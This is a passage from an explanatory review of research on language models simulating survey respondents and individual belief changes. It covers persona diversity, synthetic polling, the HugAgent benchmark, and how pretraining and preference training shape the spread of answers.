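- Complexity estimates the number of independent ways in which people differ from those around them. If everyone lies along a line, doubling the search distance roughly doubles the number of neighbours. On a flat surface it quadruples them, and with more dimensions the number grows faster still.

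The table shows the personality results for people and four of the models.

| | Coverage | Uniformity | Complexity | Fidelity to persona | Gap between "high" and "low" personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 | 0.81 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 | 0.94 | 13.7 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 | 0.80 | 4.1 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 | 0.41 | 1.1 |

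CoSER-Llama-8B, a version of Llama trained to play literary characters, collapsed the most, choosing the middle option for 84% of its answers. Qwen3-4B had the best coverage, but its simulated people differed in only about half as many independent ways as real people do. MiniMax-M2-Her's answers were evenly spread and even more complex than people's, but only 6% of real people had a simulated person with similar answers, so most of the variety was of a kind that people don't show. Increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 barely improved coverage or complexity for any model.

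The table's last two columns show how well the models followed instructions. Each persona was assigned a low, neutral or high level of each Big Five trait. Fidelity is the rank correlation between the assigned level and the persona's score on the questionnaire. The gap is the difference between the average scores of "high" and "low" personas, divided by the typical spread within each group. All five models with a fidelity above 0.9 had a gap above 6.

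High fidelity and caricature probably go together because a model scores close to 1 on fidelity only when nearly every "high" persona outscores nearly every "neutral" one, and nearly every "neutral" one outscores the "low" ones. The easiest way to achieve this is to base every answer on the trait alone, so that an extravert strongly agrees with every sociable statement. Real extraverts are sometimes quiet or dread a party, so their scores overlap with those of less outgoing people. The simulated personas match their assigned trait levels, but the population lacks people who fall between those levels.

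Xiao and colleagues compare these gaps with typical human group differences of 0.1 to 0.5, and note that psychologists already call a difference of 2 "huge". This comparison makes the models look somewhat worse than they are, because the typical figures come from groups such as men and women, whereas these personas differ on the trait the questionnaire measures. If a trait's scores follow a bell curve, the highest and lowest thirds of a real population differ by about 4 on the same scale. Qwen3-32B's gap of 13.7 is still more than three times as large.

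Combining attributes at random also produces some unusual people, who shouldn't be expected to resemble a sample of Americans. Xiao and colleagues intended this as a stress test. But when they gave Qwen3-32B the profiles of the 2,058 real participants, its answers still split into separate clusters, while the participants' own answers spread evenly.

The models collapsed differently in the moral scenarios. CoSER-Llama-8B, the most collapsed on personality, gave the most complex answers of the eight models, while Qwen3-4B gave every persona the same answer to 17 of the 131 scenarios. The persona's political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variance in any model's moral judgements, so the models did not divide these personas along political lines. In one scenario, Qwen3-32B's most conservative and most liberal personas mostly chose the same middle rating.

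### Exaggerated and erased gaps in opinion polls

Pollsters have also found caricatured groups in simulated public opinion. The Pew Research Center, which polls Americans, built digital twins from profile information and compared their answers with those from high-quality polls. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a chapter of Pew's 30 September report, Chapekis, Lau and colleagues (2026) found that synthetic respondents tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and that they made some opinions look nearly universal.

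A simulator could produce both errors by giving each person the most likely answer for their group. If 60% of tenants and 45% of homeowners support a proposal, every simulated tenant will support it and every simulated homeowner will oppose it, so a gap of 15 points becomes 100. If instead 70% of tenants and 55% of homeowners support it, everyone in the simulation will support it, and both the gap between the groups and the disagreement within them will disappear. Language models don't do exactly this, but any simulator that leans towards the most likely answer will make errors in the same direction.

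The rule would also help explain why simulations exaggerate some differences between groups and erase others. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada on seven topics, including health, crime and education. The models exaggerated group differences on some topics and compressed them on others, and they rarely matched the surveys on which groups differed most. On particular questions, they exaggerated differences by education, sex and race but erased differences in people's access to services.

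Ratto also found that the models' answers for each group were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer. Ahn and colleagues found a similar result for individuals, where the average answer to each question was more accurate than the twins. In Ratto's data, the models were less accurate for racial and ethnic minorities and for people with less education, lower incomes or no work. Pew also found that some groups fared worse than others, including Republicans and Black adults.

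### The 2026 Senate elections

An election can test a simulation without relying on another survey, as long as the simulation comes before the result. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* describes such a test on 14 competitive races and reports that the synthetic polls did not beat real surveys. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in that finding.

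Morris, Leff and Enns drew 1,000 personas for each state from a detailed statistical description of the electorate, which they had matched to the 2024 election result and recent figures on party identification. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol then estimated the probability that each persona would vote for each candidate. The researchers froze the forecasts five weeks before the election and compared them with polling averages from the same day. The table uses preliminary returns.

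| | Simulation | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin (root mean square) | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

Much of the simulation's error was a lean shared by all the races. Without the average lean, the typical errors would have been about 6.0 points for the simulation and 5.1 for the polls. Fourteen races in one year are too few to show how large the difference usually is. The simulation also benefited from real data because its personas came from an electorate that already matched the 2024 vote.

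The simulation usually matched the CNN Voter Poll's estimates on the direction of differences between groups, but it made the differences too small. Pew found the opposite. One possible reason is that GPT-6 Sol gave probabilities instead of choosing a candidate for each persona. A persona with a 60% chance of voting Democratic then counts as 0.6 of a Democratic vote, so small leanings don't become unanimous blocs. The simulation's errors were largest for young people, independents and people who hadn't voted in 2024. GPT-3 had similar trouble with independents when Argyle and colleagues tested it on the 2016 and 2020 elections.

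### When only the total matters

Anthis and colleagues argued in 2025 that simulations were already useful for pilot and exploratory studies, despite problems such as bias and lack of diversity. The main reason to agree is that a population estimate doesn't require every individual to be right. If errors about individuals are unrelated to one another, they largely cancel out:

expected squared error of the average = (shared error)² + variance of individual errors ÷ number of simulated people

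Suppose a simulator's estimate for each person is typically off by two points, but is as likely to be too high as too low. The average across 1,000 simulated people will typically be off by only 0.06 points. So a simulator can estimate how tenants feel on average even if it can't distinguish one tenant from another.

This is a good answer to the complaint that twins' answers barely track those of the people they simulate. If the researcher needs only an average, it also answers the complaint that members of a group are too alike. Even when a simulation exaggerates the gap between groups, the errors can cancel out. In the rent cap example, the simulation was one point too low for homeowners and one point too high for tenants, so the overall average was exactly right. But those errors cancel only if the two groups are the same size. If tenants made up 70% of voters, the real average would be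 3.7 and the simulated one 4.1.

Some later evidence supports using simulated respondents to study groups. In their review, Suchecki and Florès describe a method that PyMC Labs developed with Colgate-Palmolive. A model writes a free-text response to a product idea, and software converts the response into a rating. Across 57 surveys with 9,300 human responses, the method ranked products by people's intention to buy them about 90% as reliably as a repeated human survey would. They also cite a study in which adding a country's name to the prompt raised the median correlation between simulated and real national averages from −0.03 to 0.52, although researchers could still learn almost nothing about individuals from the simulations.

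Simulation also works relatively well on familiar political questions. According to Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, simulated samples came within four percentage points of the population on frequently asked questions, but the errors for subgroups averaged 10 points and reached 30 for the smallest. In later experiments, described in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns used a simulation called THESEUS. It was off by only 2.1 points on Donald Trump's approval rating, but by up to 12.8 on newer or less prominent questions. Simulation is thus most accurate on the questions pollsters already ask often, which are the ones researchers least need to simulate.

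Averaging doesn't remove errors that the simulated people share, such as the Republican lean in the Senate forecasts. When Morris and colleagues increased the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000, the error fell only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. Repeating a study doesn't reveal a shared error either. Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr ran a survey about plant-based meat alternatives in three weekly waves and generated 21 synthetic datasets alongside it. *Consistently Wrong* (2026), a post on the research blog CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, reports that the synthetic samples became good at reproducing their own earlier results but not as good at reproducing people's.

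The defence also doesn't hold for every aggregate. The share of people who hold an opinion is an aggregate, and a simulation that turns a 65% majority into near-unanimity gets it wrong. The same problem affects estimates for particular groups and estimates of how many people are strongly opposed. Some methods can restore a realistic spread of answers, but they need human data to show what the spread should be. *AI polls are fake polls* makes a more basic objection, that the main purpose of a poll is to collect new information about what people think, and a silicon sample is a model that collects none.

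Variety matters even more when simulated people influence one another. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) warns that agents resembling an "average persona" may be too similar to reproduce complex social dynamics. For example, suppose five neighbours will join a recycling scheme once 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 others have joined, respectively. The first joins immediately, which persuades the second, and soon all five have joined. If all five instead had the average threshold of two, nobody would join, because each would be waiting for two others to join first.

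## HugAgent: predicting how one person changes their mind

The neighbours in the recycling example differ in what would get them to join, and you can't tell what that is from their current opinion of the scheme. In *HugAgent*, Li, Mo and colleagues (2025) introduce a benchmark, a shared test for comparing models, that measures how well a model predicts how a particular person's views would shift if circumstances changed. The model has only a limited record of what the person has said, and they call the task average-to-individual reasoning adaptation. They have since revised the paper, and Chance Jiajie Li's MIT Media Lab profile page lists it as an oral presentation at EMNLP 2026, a conference on language processing.

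### Belief states and belief updates

Li and colleagues describe a person's position on an issue as a belief state with two parts. The stance is a rating from 1 to 10 of how strongly the person supports a policy. The reason weights are ratings from 1 to 5 of how much each of several reasons matters to that person.

belief state = (stance, reason weights)

When the person meets new evidence or imagines a changed situation, an update operator U produces the next belief state:

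new belief state = U(old belief state, evidence)

The update operator is the rule that takes a person from one belief state to the next. For an ideal reasoner it would be Bayes' rule, which gives more weight to the beliefs that best fit the new evidence. Li and colleagues use Bayes' rule as a reference point and don't assume that people follow it. In the bus lane example, the two shopkeepers had the same belief state but different update operators.

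Nobody can directly observe the rule a person follows when updating their beliefs, so the HugAgent benchmark uses two tasks with recorded answers. In belief-state inference, a model reads part of what someone has said and infers another of their beliefs. In belief update, it predicts the person's stance and how much weight they give each reason after a hypothetical change.

### The questionnaire and the interview

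Participants came from Prolific and first answered questions about their background and one or more of three topics: universal healthcare, surveillance cameras, and zoning rules that would allow taller apartment buildings. For each topic, they rated their support for the policy and then how much each of 10 to 13 reasons influenced them.

Participants then considered several scenarios. For healthcare, these included a universal system that saved each household $3,000 a year, one that cut national costs but lengthened waiting times, and one that covered only essential services. After each one, they rated their support again, along with a few of the most relevant reasons. Models have to predict these second ratings in the update task.

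Participants could type or speak their answers to an interview chatbot called Trace-Your-Thinking. The interview borrows from the think-aloud method, in which psychologists ask people to voice their thoughts while they work on a problem, so that the recording captures the steps as well as the result. But HugAgent's participants explained their opinions in reply to questions, which is closer to an ordinary research interview. They could also edit their answers before submitting them, so the transcript may be more orderly than the thinking behind it.

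The chatbot chooses its follow-up questions using a belief network, a diagram of the concepts a participant has mentioned. Arrows show what the participant thinks influences what, and whether each influence is positive or negative. Until it has found three important concepts, the chatbot mainly asks the participant to say more. It then looks for gaps in the diagram, starting with important concepts that have no link to the participant's stance. It asks questions such as "How does privacy protection affect your support for surveillance?" After that, it asks what influences those concepts and how strong the links are.

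A sample transcript shows what this can add to a questionnaire. The participant, a homeowner, opposes new apartments mainly because they might bring crime. The participant also remembers being late for work because the buses were full, and expects poorer neighbours to crowd them further. If the building had to go ahead, they would want background checks on every tenant. This last detail could help a model predict what might soften the person's opposition.

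The same transcript shows two weaknesses in the method. The chatbot treated "Negative Effect" as a separate concept and asked whether small changes in it would alter support for the policy. When it asked how low-income people related to support for the policy, the participant replied that they would be in favour and existing residents would be against. That reply is hard to turn into a single positive or negative belief.

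### What the models have to predict

One belief-state item comes from an interview about surveillance cameras. The participant said that people will oppose a system they can't trust, and that they want to feel secure. The model being tested must predict whether this person thinks more accurate and reliable technology would increase or decrease support for cameras. To create such items, Li and colleagues prompted a language model to find replies that reveal a belief about cause and effect, write a question about each one, and label the answer. A belief state formally consists of a stance and a set of weights, but each item tests only the direction of one influence. The labels also depend partly on how the language model interpreted the replies.

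In an update item on the same topic, the footage would be kept for only two days and checked only after a problem. Under this rule, the participant rated their support at 8 out of 10. They gave privacy a weight of 4, and freedom and the persistence of the policy a weight of 1 each. The model has to predict all four numbers.

More than 120 people took part, and Li and colleagues kept 54. They removed people who kept repeating themselves, mostly challenged the task, said too little, or mentioned too few ideas to form a belief network of at least five concepts. This filtering improves the data, but those who remained may be more articulate than most and therefore easier to simulate from a transcript. The 54 participants provided 356 belief-state items and 1,386 update items. Most update items are reason ratings, because each scenario has one stance question and several about reasons.

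The 2025 version also included 50 scripted characters with known rules for changing their beliefs. These characters allow larger controlled tests but can't show how real people reason. Li and colleagues treat the human data as the main test.

### How close the models come

For the belief-state task, accuracy is the share of correct choices. For updates, a prediction counts as accurate if it is within one point of the person's answer on a five-point scale, or within two points on a ten-point scale. Average error is always reported on a five-point scale. "Retest" compares participants' original answers with those they gave 14 days later.

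| | Belief-state accuracy | Update accuracy | Average update error | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' retest | 84.84% | 85.66% | 0.68 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.04% | 68.61% | 1.18 | 67.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.39% | 67.57% | 1.24 | 69.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 73.36% | 67.13% | 1.17 | 64.7 |
| GPT-4o | 74.66% | 63.11% | 1.29 | 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.18% | 58.82% | 1.40 | 64.8 |
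| Most common answer | 65.77% | 58.18% | – | – |

The models come much closer to the retest on belief states than on updates. Li and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the participants. The ranges for models and humans overlapped on belief states but not on updates, where the upper limit for the best model was 72.7% and the lower limit for the retest was 80.9%.

Models were also better at predicting what people would conclude than why. GPT-4o's accuracy was 70.47% for people's stances after a scenario but only 62.22% for how much weight they gave their reasons, and every other model showed the same pattern.

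The newest models tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are about a year old, so we don't know how well the strongest current models would do. Among the models tested, the more capable ones did only modestly better, if at all. GPT-5.1 was four points more accurate than GPT-4o on updates but slightly less accurate on belief states. Three Qwen models of very different sizes scored within 0.2 points of one another on updates.

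The combined score, which Li and colleagues call the average-to-individual score, is a weighted average of four measures:

½ × belief-state accuracy + ¼ × directional accuracy + ⅛ × update accuracy + ⅛ × closeness

Closeness is one minus the ratio of the average error to the largest error allowed. Directional accuracy measures whether the model correctly predicts if a belief will change, and in which direction. HugAgent then rescales the result so that random guessing scores 0 and the retest scores 100.

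The combined score gives half its weight to the easier task and only an eighth to update accuracy. As a result, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-5.1 have almost identical combined scores, although GPT-5.1 is eight points more accurate on updates. The separate scores are a better measure of whether a model can predict a change of mind.

### Whose interview helps

A model might do well on these tasks without using anything specific to the person. To test this, Li and colleagues changed the information in the prompt. The table shows the results for GPT-4o.

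| Information in the prompt | Belief-state accuracy | Update accuracy | Average update error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's own interview on the topic | 74.66% | 63.11% | 1.29 |
| The person's own interview on another topic | 58.56% | 44.64% | 1.62 |
| Demographics only | 58.49% | 39.83% | 1.70 |
| Another person's interview on the topic | 54.45% | 39.30% | 1.93 |

Replacing someone's interview with another person's lowered update accuracy by 24 points, so the model was using what the individual had said, not just general information about the topic from the conversation. With the wrong person's interview or with demographics alone, GPT-4o did slightly worse than random guessing, which scores about 43%.

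Li and colleagues conclude from the results for interviews on another topic that models fit each topic separately and don't learn a way of reasoning that carries over. If a model had inferred from the healthcare interview that someone dislikes redistribution, it could use this to predict their view of affordable housing. But with an interview on another topic, GPT-4o scored less than 0.1 points higher on belief states than with demographics alone, and about five points higher on updates. Qwen2.5-32B predicted updates more accurately from another person's interview on the same topic (38.16%) than from the person's own interview on a different one (33.13%).

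People's views on one topic may also be only weakly related to their views on another. If so, even a perfect model of the person would do much worse after the swap. A regression across HugAgent's three topics, like the one Ahn and colleagues fitted to the twins' survey records, would help show how much of the drop is due to the model.

Li and colleagues offer some evidence that people's values carry over from one topic to another. One participant opposes new apartments and supports cameras because they fear crime, and objects to redistribution in both housing and healthcare. However, this participant wants the government to stay out of housing but welcomes its use of cameras to catch criminals. A model that had learned only that this person distrusts government would have wrongly predicted that they oppose the cameras.

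For four participants examined more closely, GPT-4o had a higher combined score when given an interview on another topic than when given only demographics. The scores were 55 and 27 for one participant, and 84 and 44 for another. Across the whole sample, however, it scored 10 with the interview and 27 with demographics. Since the other three measures were as good or better with the interview, the lower score must have come from directional accuracy. The four cases show only that an interview can sometimes be useful beyond its own topic.

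Part of the gain from a person's own interview may also come from the questionnaire. According to the 2025 version, the full prompt added survey answers as well as the transcript. If those answers included the person's ratings before the scenario, a model could often get within the tolerance band by repeating them. Comparing the models with a rule that repeats each person's earlier rating would show how much they had learned about changes of mind.

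### Longer interviews and better updates

Li and colleagues expected accuracy to rise with transcript length and then level off. This was roughly true for belief states but not for updates.

| Questions and answers in the prompt | GPT-4o, belief states | GPT-4o, updates | Qwen2.5-32B, belief states | Qwen2.5-32B, updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 71.68% | 64.19% | 68.84% | 61.79% |
| 10 | 70.65% | 64.22% | 73.02% | 60.73% |
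| 20 or more | 74.66% | 63.11% | 77.17% | 58.96% |

An experiment with another Qwen model and 23 of the participants suggests why. When Li and colleagues kept the first seven answers about surveillance and replaced the rest with unrelated chat about the weather, the model predicted belief updates as accurately as before, or slightly more so. When they removed the first seven answers and kept the rest, accuracy dropped sharply. They conclude that a few revealing answers matter more than the length of the interview.

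Those early answers may mostly reveal the person's stance. The sample transcript opens with a question about how strongly the participant supports or opposes the policy, and someone who is firmly against it will probably still be fairly negative after most scenarios. The chatbot designed its later questions to bring out the person's reasons, but the answers did little to improve predictions of how the person would respond to the scenarios. Either the answers added little information or the model couldn't use it.

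Selecting the relevant parts of the interview doesn't solve the problem either. Qwen2.5-32B reached 51.90% on updates when software gave it only the five answers worded most like the question. Matching by meaning raised this to 59.24%, about the same as with the whole interview, but lowered its accuracy on belief states.

### Whether a belief changes, and which way

The revised version of HugAgent splits directional accuracy into two parts. Change detection is how often the model correctly predicts whether a person's answer will change at all. Direction inference is how often it gets the direction right, counting only cases where it predicted a change and the person did change. The score combines them:

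directional accuracy = 0.3 × change detection + 0.7 × direction inference

On healthcare, GPT-4o scored 49.36% for change detection and 88.89% for direction inference, compared with 80.00% and 96.67% for the retest. A model can often get the direction right from general knowledge, because most people will like a policy more if it saves them money. But predicting which person won't be moved by the savings requires information about that person. The results suggest that models are better at predicting a typical reaction than at predicting who will have it.

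The direction scores leave out every case in which the model missed a change, so they are easy to overrate. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 100% for direction on healthcare but only 38.30% for change detection. The direction scores also seem to be based on very few cases. The change detection percentages on healthcare all fit a total of 47 items, far fewer than the 472 healthcare items in the update task. GPT-4o scored 88.89% for direction in all five runs, which fits 8 correct out of 9, or 16 out of 18. The gap between direction and change detection scores appears for nearly every model and topic, so it is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

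Directional accuracy also depends heavily on how it is defined. In the 2025 version, it was the share of cases in which the model correctly predicted an increase, a decrease or no change, and GPT-4o scored 55.03%. Its revised score is 82.27%, although its update accuracy and average error are the same in both versions.

Under the older definition, a baseline that always chose the most common outcome scored 59.82%, better than every model. The revised score gives no credit for direction to a baseline that always predicts "no change", so that baseline can score at most 30%. This rewards models for trying to predict changes, but it also hides that they were worse than a constant guess at predicting outcomes overall.

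### The ceiling and the tolerance bands

The human ceiling is based on only 13 of the 54 participants. Eighteen took the retest, and Li and colleagues kept those whose demographic answers were consistent. The ceiling for updates was 85.66%, compared with 88.22% in the 2025 version, which kept only 10 people. People who return for a second session and describe themselves consistently may also hold steadier opinions, which would make the ceiling too high for the full sample. The 95% confidence interval for the retest, from 80.91% to 90.40%, doesn't account for this possible bias.

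The tolerance bands raise the update scores by counting near misses as correct. On a five-point scale, a prediction of 3 is counted as correct unless the person answers 1 or 5. When Li and colleagues required exact matches, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 63.11% to 24.71%. Random guessing would match exactly 20% of the time on a five-point scale and 10% on a ten-point scale. The ranking of models also changes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the most accurate with the original bands but fifth under exact matching, where Gemini 2.5 Pro leads with 35.65%.

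However, the models also did worse than people on average error, which doesn't use the bands. That error was 0.68 points on the retest and at least 1.17 for every model.

The wide bands also help explain why always giving the most common answer scores 58.18% on updates, about the same as GPT-5-mini and the Qwen models. (The 2025 version gives this baseline an average error of 2.54, which can't be on the same five-point scale as the models' errors, because with 58% of its predictions inside the bands, the error on that scale could be at most about 2.25.) By the same measure as in the interview study, GPT-4o closes 18% of the gap between this baseline and the retest on updates, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 closes 38%. On belief states, they close 47% and 54%.

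The averages also don't show how much the results differ between participants. GPT-4o's update accuracy ranged from 26% to 92%, and for five of the 54 participants it was below random guessing. HugAgent has too few participants to show much about what makes someone hard to simulate.

### Reported reasons and ways of reasoning

HugAgent records what people say about their reasons, which may not be what influences their views. Someone might give fairness a weight of 5 because it sounds respectable, while mainly worrying about the value of their house. The weights also leave out how the reasons fit together. On the zoning questionnaire, participants rated how much each reason influenced them, but not whether it made them more or less supportive, so two people could give traffic the same weight and draw opposite conclusions from it. The interview can reveal such differences, but the update scores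 only measure whether a model predicts the ratings.

The scenarios are also hypothetical. A participant who says that lower rents would raise their support from 3 to 6 is predicting their own reaction, and might react differently if rents fell. To measure actual changes, *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) had people read comments from r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users invite others to argue against their opinions, and recorded how their beliefs changed. The six models tested couldn't predict how convincing people found individual comments. The study concludes that models can simulate belief updates only under specific conditions, if at all, and that demographic or personality information isn't enough.

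In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026), 341 people answered questions on a topic, saw other participants' responses, and could then change their own. LLM twins built from their demographics and personality changed their answers to match the others more readily than the real people did. HugAgent's change-detection score would not single out this error, because it treats predicting a change that didn't happen the same as missing one that did. In a simulated community, models that adapt too easily to others would also make opinions converge faster than they do among real people.

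Records of people thinking aloud allow a more direct comparison between models' reasoning and people's. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026), models were given what a student had just said while working on a problem and generated the next remark. Some prompts also included the problem, the student's earlier inputs and the tutor's feedback. The models were "overly coherent, verbose, and confident", according to the paper's subtitle. A simulator could therefore give a plausible explanation for a person's answer but leave out the hesitation and confusion in that person's thinking.

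Another approach is to infer how people reason from their mistakes instead of asking them to describe their reasoning. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026) gave simulated people problems with a tempting wrong answer and compared them with people who had done the same tasks. In a typical problem, you overtake the runner in second place and have to say what place you are in now. Many people say first, but the answer is second. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never gave the tempting answer in any of 150 simulated profiles, so its simulated people couldn't differ in this respect the way real people do. Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro did make such mistakes in preliminary tests, so with those models it is at least possible to check whether the right personas make them.

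## How training favours the typical answer

The people Claude Sonnet 4.6 simulated never gave the tempting answer to the problem about the runners, probably because its developers trained it to solve such problems correctly. Pretraining, the stage that produces a base model, rewards a model for giving each answer as often as people do. Post-training can instead reward it for giving one answer every time.

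### Next-word prediction and the mixture of people

During pretraining, the model incurs a loss that depends on the probability it gave to the token that came next in the text:

loss = −log(probability given to the actual next token)

Suppose a town is voting on a bypass, and the persona describes a voter only as a 45-year-old woman who lives there. Of the women who fit this description, 60% support the road and 40% oppose it. If the model gives "support" a probability of q, its average loss over these women is

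average loss = −0.6 × log q − 0.4 × log(1 − q)

| Probability given to "support" | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 0.92 | 1.06 |
| 0.99 | 1.85 |

The loss is lowest when the model's probability equals the real share of supporters, and it rises steeply if the model becomes too sure of the majority view. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) use this property to teach models whole distributions of answers. The property holds unless the model sees the same data so often that it starts to memorise them.

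An ideal base model therefore reproduces the mix of answers given by people who fit the persona, rather than their average answer. If the 60% who support the bypass rate it 6 out of 7 and the 40% who oppose it rate it 2, the average rating is 4.4. The ideal model would answer 6 in 60% of cases and 2 in the other 40%, and never 4.

More detail in the persona changes the mixture:

P(answer | persona) = sum over kinds of people of P(answer | kind) × P(kind | persona)

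For example, the persona might also include the fact that the woman owns a café that depends on passing drivers. Most women who fit that description would probably oppose the bypass, so the ideal prediction would shift towards "oppose". Next-word prediction thus rewards a model for using relevant details about a person. But when the persona gives only age, sex and town, even a perfect model can't tell whether a particular woman supports or opposes the bypass.

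### From a mixture to one answer

Drawing each answer from the right mixture doesn't make a simulated person's answers consistent with each other. Suppose that every supporter of the bypass would also sign a petition for it, and no opponent would. If a researcher asks about the road and the petition in separate prompts, 48% of the simulated women will contradict themselves, either by supporting the road but refusing to sign or by opposing it but signing. With ten such questions, fewer than 1% will answer consistently as a supporter or an opponent. Each question will still have the correct 60/40 split, so checking one question at a time won't reveal the problem.

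Including the earlier answers in the prompt makes the simulated woman consistent, because an ideal base model continues as the kind of person who gave them. However, her first answer was still a random draw, so her view matches the real woman's in only 52% of cases (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

A researcher can raise this to 60% by always taking the most likely answer, "support". Every simulated woman then supports the bypass, instead of 60% of them. Lowering the temperature has the same effect more gradually. It raises each probability to the power of 1/temperature and rescales the results to add up to 1, so a temperature of 0.5 turns a 60/40 split into 69/31.

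### How preference training sharpens the mixture

Post-training can sharpen the mixture before a researcher chooses any settings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method, people compare pairs of replies and developers train a reward model to predict which reply people will prefer. They then train the language model to earn a high reward without moving too far from its starting point:

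objective = average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is large when the new model often gives replies that the starting model rarely gave. The number β sets how much this distance counts. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible solution:

new probability ∝ base probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

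The symbol ∝ means that the probabilities still need rescaling to add up to 1. Physicists call this form the Boltzmann distribution, and according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

In the bypass example, suppose "support" earns a reward one point higher than "oppose", and β is 0.5. The formula multiplies the odds of "support" by exp(1 ÷ 0.5), or about 7.39. The weights become 0.6 × 7.39 = 4.43 for "support" and 0.4 for "oppose", so the probability of "support" rises from 60% to 4.43 ÷ 4.83, or about 92%.

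The formula favours the answer with the higher reward, which need not be the common one. If "oppose" had the one-point advantage, its probability would rise from 40% to 83%. If the rewards were equal, the split would stay at 60/40. In practice, though, common answers often get higher rewards. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes much of the loss of variety to "typicality bias", the tendency of human raters to prefer familiar text.

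Disagreement among the raters doesn't protect the minority answer either. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out what happens when a share p of raters prefers one of two replies. The standard reward model turns this into a reward gap of log(p ÷ (1 − p)), so training multiplies the odds of the preferred reply by

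(p ÷ (1 − p)) to the power of 1/β

Developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. If 80% of raters prefer one reply to another and β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the preferred reply by 4 to the tenth power, or about a million. Two replies that were equally likely at the start end up at 99.9999% and 0.0001%. Without the penalty for distance, a model that maximises reward would always give the more popular reply, however small the majority. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) gives the example of a 51/49 preference.

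Sharpening can be useful in an assistant because raters make mistakes, and favouring the majority filters out some of them. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in a widely used preference dataset, and that much of this disagreement is probably noise. But sharpening also removes disagreement that reflects real differences of opinion.

These are idealised cases. Training doesn't necessarily reach the best solution, and raters usually judge whole replies to ordinary requests, not survey answers given in someone else's role, so experiments are needed to show whether the effect carries over to simulated people. A small experiment in *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) confirms the basic mechanism. After reinforcement learning with the standard distance penalty, a model built to solve database problems in five different styles produced most of its solutions in a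 single style.

### Asking for a 70/30 split

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to choose A with a probability of 70% and B with a probability of 30%, and repeated the request 200 times. It chose A every time. When they swapped the percentages, its choice changed to B, so it was responding to the instruction but not producing the requested split. Yet when they asked for the whole distribution in one reply, it correctly gave 70% and 30%.

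The same thing happened with personas. Jang and colleagues combined 20 opinion questions with five demographic personas and prompted GPT-4o with each combination 50 times. It gave the same answer all 50 times for 57% of the combinations. Raising the temperature to its maximum of 2 wouldn't restore the variety. In some of the tests with known targets, the model gave one option such a high probability that recovering a 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 17.

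To find out where the problem starts, Jang and colleagues compared models before and after post-training on five target distributions. They measured total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to turn the model's distribution into the target. For OLMo-2, whose developers released a version from each stage, the distance rose steadily:

| Stage of OLMo-2 | Average distance from the target |
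|---|---|
| Base model | 0.24 |
| After training on example replies | 0.32 |
| After preference training | 0.41 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 0.44 |

Preference training is only part of the cause. The distance had already grown when the model learned to imitate example replies, but further next-word training on code didn't increase it for Qwen2.5. The base models weren't reliable either. All three that Jang and colleagues tested missed both uneven targets with five options by a wide margin.

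### Psych-201 and the fit to human behaviour

The broadest evidence on post-training comes from *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026). The team assembled Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments, with about 26 million responses from 208,021 participants. Each transcript covers one person's whole session. In one experiment, participants see compounds such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and press a key to say whether each is a real word.

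A model reads the transcript up to each response and assigns probabilities to what the person might do next. Binz and colleagues scored the predictions with the same kind of loss that pretraining uses, so a lower score means a closer fit to human behaviour. They compared base models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families with their post-trained versions.

Post-training worsened the fit in almost every comparison. The effect size (Cohen's d) averaged 0.11 for instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, and 0.14 for reasoning training. Both are below the 0.2 that psychologists conventionally call small.

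The gap has also widened across generations of instruction-tuned Qwen models, with d rising from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Over the same generations, the base models became better at predicting human behaviour. Post-training now loses more of what the base model had learned, but the wider gap doesn't show on its own that newer assistants predict people's behaviour less accurately than older ones did.

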